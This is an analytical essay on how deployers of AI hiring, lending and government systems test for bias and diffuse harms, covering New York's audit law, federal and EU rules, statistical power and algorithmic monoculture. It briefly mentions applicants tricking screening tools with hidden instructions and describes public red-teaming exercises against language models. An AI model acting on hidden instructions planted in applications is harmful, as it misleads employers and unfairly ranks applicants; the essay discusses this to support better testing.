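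The law requires no figures for age, disability or pregnancy, so the applicants suing Workday over age bias would learn nothing about it from one of these audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) traced this narrow focus and the law's definition of a covered tool partly to industry lobbying.

The calculation leaves out other harms. An audit doesn't have to check whether high scorers do the job well, or whether applicants can trick the tool with hidden instructions. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a bank of résumés and invites people to apply, so someone who is never invited won't appear in any ratio. An audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which could in principle show whether the same people are failing everywhere. But the required ratios compare groups, so they would look the same whether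 ten employers rejected the same people or different ones.

### Why a missing audit isn't proof of a violation

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students in the fall of 2023 to search for audits as a job seeker would. The students searched 391 employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 employers with published audits and 13 with notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

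An employer can have no audit on its website without breaking the law, so the study doesn't show that about 95% of employers were breaking it. The employer may not use a hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may also be waiting for an auditor, be keeping a completed audit private, or have posted one where nobody could find it. Some of these break the law and others don't, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

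The definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives 34% of the weight to a tool's score, 33% to work experience and 33% to a writing sample, the tool needs an audit. If the employer then moves one percentage point from the score to experience, and never lets the score overrule other conclusions, the tool no longer needs one, although hardly any applicant's chances have changed. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

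An employer with a bad result also has a reason to keep it private, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the fine. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer in the *Null Compliance* research had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the main study began, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

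The law did change at least one company's behavior. The company told the researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This removed the tools' risk for New Yorkers, but it also meant nobody had to test the tools for everyone else.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The work took a team of six people hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit.

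In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios instead of audits, and found only nine of 386 below 0.8. These results are compatible because a complete audit contains 23 ratios. Three are always 1 because they belong to the most successful group in each comparison, but if each of the other 20 independently had a 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 46% of audits would include at least one such ratio. Small groups would produce some of these by chance. So the 53% doesn't show that half the tools discriminate, but the low share of ratios in the earlier study isn't very reassuring either. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that many, if not most, of the tools on the market break the four-fifths rule, which suggests that the published audits are a favorable sample.

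The quality of the audits varied a lot. Employers that have too few records of a tool's real use may use test data, which means any other data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the tool. In 83% of audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes of most of them. Several employers that use HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seem to have posted results from the same analysis, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the data came from each employer.

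The rules leave most of these choices open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor decides how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The employer can also limit the data to one period or region, as long as the summary explains why.

Nearly every audit covered only the groups the law lists. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* how their audit company, Eticas, adapted its broader method for finding bias into a product that meets this law's requirements. An employer that only wants to comply has little reason to buy the broader version. MIND Interview's bias test in Singapore likewise covered only the law's categories.

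This doesn't show that the law narrowed anyone's testing, because there is no sign that employers tested for age bias before 2023 and then stopped. A required audit could still discourage further tests by making a tool look safer than it is. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but ratios for sex and race can't establish that. A manager who believed the vendor's claim would see no reason to pay for a disability test.

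### How the city enforced it

The city waits for complaints before it acts, but a rejected applicant may not know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the tool needed an audit. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The staff also made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department's reviewers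 hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 17 are potential issues, and one company may account for several, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. Still, the department missed problems that were visible on the companies' own websites. All 32 companies had published something to review, so the reviews provide little information about employers that published nothing.

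The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has also gained money, staff and a research and analytics division under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine has made algorithmic decisions a priority and plans to rely on enforcing existing laws, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. It is too early to say whether any of this has led more employers to commission audits.

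### Federal agencies as deployers

The US government requires its own agencies to test AI too, but lets them decide what to test for. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, issued memorandum M-25-21. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

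An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, arrange human oversight and offer people a remedy or appeal, according to the National Law Review. It must stop or pause any use that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would unacceptably impede critical operations, and the agency has to publish the waiver with a justification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also tells agencies to report waivers alongside their yearly inventories of AI uses. The number of waivers granted is unclear.

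The latest inventories list more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 federal agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 that agencies had labeled high-impact, or 12.3%. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them, according to Government Executive (2026). A year earlier, under the Biden administration's broader definition, agencies had put 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the equivalent categories.

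More than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing their risks. The share that met the requirements could be higher or lower than the share with complete entries, because an agency may have tested a system without reporting it, or filled in every box after a poor test. Agencies also had to publish their inventories by January 28, 2026, about two months before the deadline for adopting the required practices. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025. Friedler accepted that the department might still be applying them.

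The wording of the definition makes it fairly easy for an agency to leave a system out. Brookings matched some of the uses across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, compared with 175 that kept a high-impact label. The 32 included software for sorting threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the system was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be true of software that only puts threats in order, but a threat near the bottom of the list may go unread for a long time.

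FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies put another 110 uses in a category for systems that are presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies judged not to be. Around the compliance deadline in April, several agencies changed their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. A closer look may have justified some of these changes, but removing the label also takes much less work than testing. Friedler suggested asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to determine than whether it is the principal basis for the decision.

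Agencies classify their own systems, as employers do in New York, but agencies leave more of a record. They have to list a use even if they decide it isn't high-impact, so analysts could count the 110 and the 32 and question the agencies' reasons. An employer that decides Local Law 144 doesn't apply to its tool doesn't have to tell anyone.

### What the EU will ask of deployers

The EU's AI Act gives most of the testing to providers, its term for the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and thresholds set in advance. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit scoring.

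Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and report serious incidents. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They also have to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Monitoring could reveal a fault after launch, but the article doesn't require deployers to test for bias or any other particular harm before launch.

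Article 27 requires some deployers to do a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It covers public bodies, private organizations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The lender with the AI assistant would have to do this assessment if the assistant evaluates borrowers' credit. A private company that screens job applicants generally would not, although New York would require it to get an audit.

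The assessment must describe how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. Article 27 doesn't list harms, but it concerns fundamental rights, so discrimination and loss of privacy clearly belong in the assessment. An honest assessment could hardly leave out the lender's dialect speakers. But Article 27 doesn't require any tests, so the lender could describe the risk to them, promise to handle complaints, and launch without asking the assistant a single question in the dialect. The lender must notify the national authority of the assessment's results but doesn't have to publish them.

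Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with a regulation it published on July 24 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and both articles are in section 3. The new date is December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring or credit tools, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is to give standards bodies time to write the technical standards that companies will follow (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026)).

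Self-classification matters in Europe too, though the provider does most of it. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision. The deployer's duties then no longer apply either. But the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, which would cover most software that scores applicants. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification around the time of the delay, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

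The 2026 changes may also make it easier to test for bias. A company can't compare results by ethnicity unless it knows people's ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The new regulation widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Whether better drafting would fix this

Supporters of required tests can reply that most of these faults come from how legislators wrote the rules and how officials enforced them. Gerchick and colleagues criticize New York's audits, but they recommend stronger laws: a public collection of all audits, more protected groups, better access for auditors, ratios calculated at the cutoffs employers actually use, and an enforcement agency that penalizes missing reports. They also suggest that employers register an audit with the agency before using a tool.

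Null compliance looks especially easy to reduce. The city could require every large employer to state publicly each year whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it thinks the law doesn't cover that software, to explain why. An employer that posted neither an audit nor a statement would then be visibly breaking the law. Employers could still lie or stretch the definition, but they would have to do so in writing.

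There is also good evidence that the honesty of required audits depends on who picks the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. New York lets employers and vendors choose their auditors, much as Gujarat did with plants before the experiment. The comparison is imperfect because a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than an impact ratio that depends on private hiring records.

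The Gujarat experiment shows that required tests can be done more honestly, but not that a requirement makes organizations test for more risks. The best evidence that it does comes from New York, where at least 31 organizations had published audits by late 2024. Many of these audits include unflattering ratios that the public would probably never have seen otherwise. Some of the organizations may already have been testing privately, though, and the effect may not last. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 audit reports from 2023 and found only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool stays in use.

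New York's ratio is precise enough for an outsider to check the arithmetic, but it covers only the groups and the kind of harm that the city named. OMB's testing rule can cover any risk an agency identifies, so an agency can comply while identifying only a few. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a few exact tests for common harms and a public explanation of how the deployer dealt with other harms. Even then, the tests would lag behind new uses of AI, and the explanations could become boilerplate.

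Age bias would be a good candidate for the short list, but adding it would take more than naming age in the law. US employers generally avoid asking applicants their age, partly for fear of discrimination claims, and DCWP doesn't let auditors guess missing characteristics. An audit by age would therefore put most applicants in the unknown category. But the rules already allow test data when real records are insufficient, so an auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in graduation year and compare the scores.

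## Whether a single organization can test for diffuse harms

An employer that submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age can learn whether its own tool marks down older people, but not whether the applicants it rejects are also being rejected everywhere else. Even a willing and skilled deployer can miss a diffuse harm, either because it has too few cases to detect a small difference or because the evidence is in other organizations' records. A large deployer may have enough cases, but its size helps much less in learning what other organizations decided.

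### How many cases a small difference takes

Suppose the lender's assistant gets 2.0% of questions wrong when customers write in standard English and 2.5% when they write in a dialect. If dialect speakers ask 2 million questions a year, they get 10,000 more wrong answers than they would at the lower rate. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly this many answers from each group:

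*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ of 2.0% and 2.5%, *n* is about 13,800, so the tester has to grade about 27,600 answers in all. The number is large mainly because the formula divides by the square of the small difference between the two rates.

A red-team exercise with 300 prompts for each group would produce about six errors in one group and seven or eight in the other. It would have roughly a 7% chance of detecting the difference, barely above its 5% chance of a false alarm. The tester could reliably detect a gap only if the dialect speakers' error rate reached about 6.6%, more than three times the other group's.

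The tester could save work by asking every question in both forms of English, because the assistant will get many hard questions wrong both times. Suppose it gets 1.5% of questions wrong in both versions, 0.5% wrong only in standard English and 1.0% wrong only in the dialect. About 4,700 pairs would then be enough. That is a third of the work, but still far more than the few hundred cases most testers ran in the Singapore pilot.

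Somebody also has to grade the answers. A second language model could do it cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. If both models misread the dialect in the same way, the grader would mark wrong answers as correct, and the lender would miss the errors it is looking for.

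A national bank could afford to do all this properly, and so could a supplier with many customers. A small lender probably couldn't.

### What ten separate audits would miss

Suppose that ten employers each reject 20% of applicants, and that everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular person is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they use an identical model on the same data, all ten reject the same 20% of applicants. Each employer's own audit would look the same in both cases.

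One in ten million is an unrealistic baseline, though, because employers look for some of the same qualities. Suppose 10% of applicants are poorly qualified, and each employer independently rejects 80% of them and about 13% of everyone else. Each employer still rejects 20% of applicants, but all ten now reject about 1%, even though they share no software. A tester who found that all ten employers reject 1% of applicants would therefore have no evidence of a shared fault. To interpret the count, the tester needs to estimate how often sensible employers would reject the same applicants without a shared fault, which is the hardest part of the research on this subject.

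### Evidence that different systems fail the same people

The best-known theoretical work on the subject, Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), is about a different harm, which is that the firms themselves hire worse people. It models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, using either their own ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice instead of a choice from an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm can be better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. Each firm's own test would correctly show that the algorithm is more accurate, so the firms could make worse hires by sharing it and never find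 out. The result doesn't show how many applicants both firms would reject, which Kleinberg and Raghavan treat as a separate concern.

Some later theoretical work finds less cause for concern. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that if firms choose rationally whether to share a tool, the loss can only be modest, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. But both results concern total welfare, and a market can match people to jobs fairly well overall while every employer rejects the same few applicants.

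Commercial AI systems tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three companies' systems at each of three tasks, using eleven datasets. In one dataset of spoken digits, the three systems misidentified 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, shared failures were more common than they would be if errors were independent.

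Some recordings are harder than others, but Toups and colleagues estimate that difficulty alone could explain the results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They also found that progress mostly helped people whom other systems already served well. When one system improved, cases that both of the others got wrong made up 27% of its possible improvements but only 10% of its actual ones. The company would see its accuracy rise and have no sign that it was still failing people whom the other systems also failed.

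Replacing software with people wouldn't necessarily help. Toups and colleagues found that two dermatologists' successes and failures in diagnosing skin images coincided even more than those of two AI models.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the average rate, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. One reason the same people were turned down repeatedly is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance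 could count against later applications during that time.

People who find a job early also stop applying, so those who reach a tenth application may be unusually likely to fail. A simulation by the same team mostly avoids that problem. The team scored 939 applicants with 495 of the company's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But when the simulated applicants applied to a more realistic range of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring their chance of failing all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

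Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where shared rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies decided independently. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the experimenters had made the applications about equally attractive, so even companies that agree about who is qualified would have had little reason to reject the same applicants.

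### Language models in hiring and lending

The pymetrics models scored games, but newer studies test language models that read applications. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model drawn at random from a set of 20, about 20% got no interview, so many people were left out even when firms used a variety of models. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get no interview, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

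But missed interviews don't always mean that fewer people get jobs. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which 30 firms each hire one of 60 people, so 30 people get jobs whichever models the firms use. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared one model, since the top-ranked applicants could choose among several offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. If the firms chose at random, a person who applied to 30 of them was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one, but only about twice as likely if the firms shared a model. A shared model could therefore help people who don't have time to send 30 applications.

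In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten openly available models to choose between two invented job candidates at a time. They counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine models usually preferred the other person. The share of candidates shut out rose from 5.6% before post-training, the stage of development that makes a model follow instructions, to 17.3% after it. Most of the rise came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would want. But eight models also became less favorable to older candidates, and the finished models shut out 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones.

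Submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age could expose age bias in one employer's hiring tool, but it wouldn't show that a 55-year-old rejected by that tool will probably do no better with other employers. Bone and colleagues write that individual firms would find it hard even to identify this kind of problem.

That may be slightly too pessimistic. The study's final evaluation took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so a large employer could run its applications through several models that its rivals might be using. This would show how far the models agree, but not which models the rivals use, what instructions they add or how much weight they give the scores. The study used short, structured profiles and mid-sized models, so its percentages may not apply to the leading commercial models.

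The evidence on lending is thinner. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that trying another bank protects people much less when the banks make the same mistakes. Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, used language models as the borrowers. When every borrower saw a menu with "borrow more" at the top, the market ended with 58% more debt than when "repay" came first, although the order carried no information. A company could notice that its own AI agent favors the first option, but the effect on the market depends on how many other agents see the same menu. Li's study doesn't address whether several lenders refuse the same people.

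*Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), which tested language models on real mortgage applications, describes a harm that a single lender could find. The models sometimes gave "Other" as the reason for a refusal, so applicants would not know what to fix before applying to another lender. A lender that compared only approval rates would miss this.

### Which harms need more than one organization

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system and its parts produce, such as how often it makes false claims. The human interaction layer covers effects on the people who use it, such as whether they believe those claims. The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as whether people stop trusting the news. The researchers, who worked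 at Google DeepMind, think AI developers are best placed to test capabilities, companies that build applications to study human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies to study systemic impact.

The layers help to sort harms by what it takes to detect them:

| Harm | Layer | What it takes to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about loan fees | Capability | A few hundred questions before launch |
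| A large gap in error rates between dialects | Capability | A few hundred questions in each dialect before launch |
| A gap of 2.0% against 2.5% | Capability | Thousands of graded answers, usually from a large deployer or a supplier |
| Staff who stop checking the system's work | Human interaction | A trial with staff, then monitoring |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Human interaction | Following the same users for months |
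| The same applicants failing everywhere | Systemic impact | Decisions from many organizations, matched by applicant |
| Less public trust in the news | Systemic impact | Surveys of the general public |

The layer alone doesn't determine who can run the test. Most small deployers could not detect a gap of half a percentage point, even though measuring it is an ordinary capability test. But the maker of a companion app already has most of the data it needs to study emotional dependence, so lack of data would be a poor reason to skip the test. It mainly needs time and a fair comparison, because lonely people may use the app more to begin with. It could set a daily limit for a random subset of new users and compare how they and the other new users are doing after six months.

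Weidinger and colleagues searched for published safety evaluations in 2023 and found few outside the capability layer. That fits the difficulty of testing beyond that layer, but it also means a deployer looking for a ready-made test would mostly have found tests of what a model produces.

### Whether outside evaluators fill the gap

Outside testers might cover what a deployer can't see. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of who evaluates what. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each one from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and data labelers' working conditions. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand how the evaluation worked.

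Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. These scores measure how detailed a report is, so a badly designed test with full documentation could score 3. How the team found its sources also probably explains part of the gap. A developer's report scored 0 on any topic it left out, while the team found outside studies by searching for each topic, so those studies would rarely score 0.

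Trends among developers are more informative. Reporting on environmental costs averaged at least 2.0 for models released in mid-2022, but only 0.18 for those from the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias fell from about 1.4 in mid-2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 1.09 the next quarter. Some quarters include only four or five models, so the bias figures could easily vary by chance. The environmental decline is harder to dismiss because developers had already shown they could report these costs.

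The team also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies concentrate on toxic content because it threatens their reputations more than bias and unequal performance do. These are individual opinions, but they match the argument that organizations test for what could hurt them. A third interviewee called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies report nothing for fear of looking bad.

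Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but they can't work out how much electricity its training used or what the people who labeled its data earned unless the developer discloses the figures. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned data-labeling work.

The study also covers models before anyone puts them to a particular use, and deliberately leaves out effects on society such as inequality. A score of 2.64 is therefore not evidence that anyone has tested the lender's assistant with its own instructions, or checked whether several lenders are refusing the same people.

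### Ways to pool the evidence

Public red teaming invites people outside a company to attack its systems. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose that public bodies help organize it, partly to support small companies that can't afford their own red teams. They describe three exercises from late 2024. The first was part of a NIST pilot and was open to any adult living in the US. In it, 457 people enrolled to attack three language models, for example by trying to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The 30 highest scorers then went to a security conference, where they tested office software from four companies using risk categories from NIST's Generative AI Profile. In the third exercise, with Singapore's IMDA, participants looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

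Such exercises can find problems that a company's own staff would miss, especially in languages the staff don't speak. The paper describes how the organizers designed the exercises but gives no figures on what the testers found. Such figures would not be error rates, because red teamers look for failures. Detecting the lender's gap between dialects would require 457 people to each submit about 60 questions typical of real use, which is feasible but is a different exercise from red teaming. Choosing the top scorers for the second event also favored people who are good at breaking software, who may not be the people the software harms.

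Incident databases collect failures after they happen. Weidinger and colleagues mention two, the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD. Both depend heavily on news reports, which makes them useful for learning what has gone wrong elsewhere. For example, a letting agency that had never considered the risk of invented evictions might find a case there.

But these databases don't record how often a system worked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, and they include only failures that somebody noticed. The lender's dialect speakers would get 40,000 wrong answers a year even at the lower error rate. The 10,000 additional wrong answers they get at the higher rate look no different, and no newspaper would report one. Similarly, an applicant whom ten employers reject can show a journalist only ten ordinary rejections.

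Deployers could also share the testing itself. If 28 small lenders with the same supplier each graded 500 answers from each group, they would together have enough to detect the gap between 2.0% and 2.5%. They would have to use the same questions, grade the answers the same way, and also check each lender separately, because a combined figure can hide a problem. Across all applications to pymetrics employers, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of those with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants, and these positions received a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The pooled audits that New York allows could hide this kind of pattern.

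Finding people who fail everywhere requires records that track each person across organizations. US law requires many mortgage lenders to report their decisions on individual applications, including the applicant's race and sex. But the public data don't identify applicants, so researchers can't tell whether two refusals went to the same applicant. A vendor such as pymetrics can track people across its own customers, and it let independent researchers do so. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from being as open, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access.

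A cheaper approach would use invented applications instead of real people's records. A regulator could send the same 1,000 applications to ten employers, have each screen them as usual, and collect the lists of rejections. If each employer rejected 20%, about 200 applications would be rejected by all ten if they used one model in the same way, and almost certainly none would be if they decided independently. For a fairer comparison, experienced recruiters could separately screen the same applications without shared software, to show how many are still rejected by everyone.

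Bone and colleagues similarly want regulators to use standardized audits to measure how similar hiring biases are across firms. The audits' invented applications would have to resemble real ones, including the odd job titles and gaps in employment that might confuse a model. An employer that recognized them could treat them more carefully than usual, so the regulator would do better to submit them through the ordinary application page without warning.
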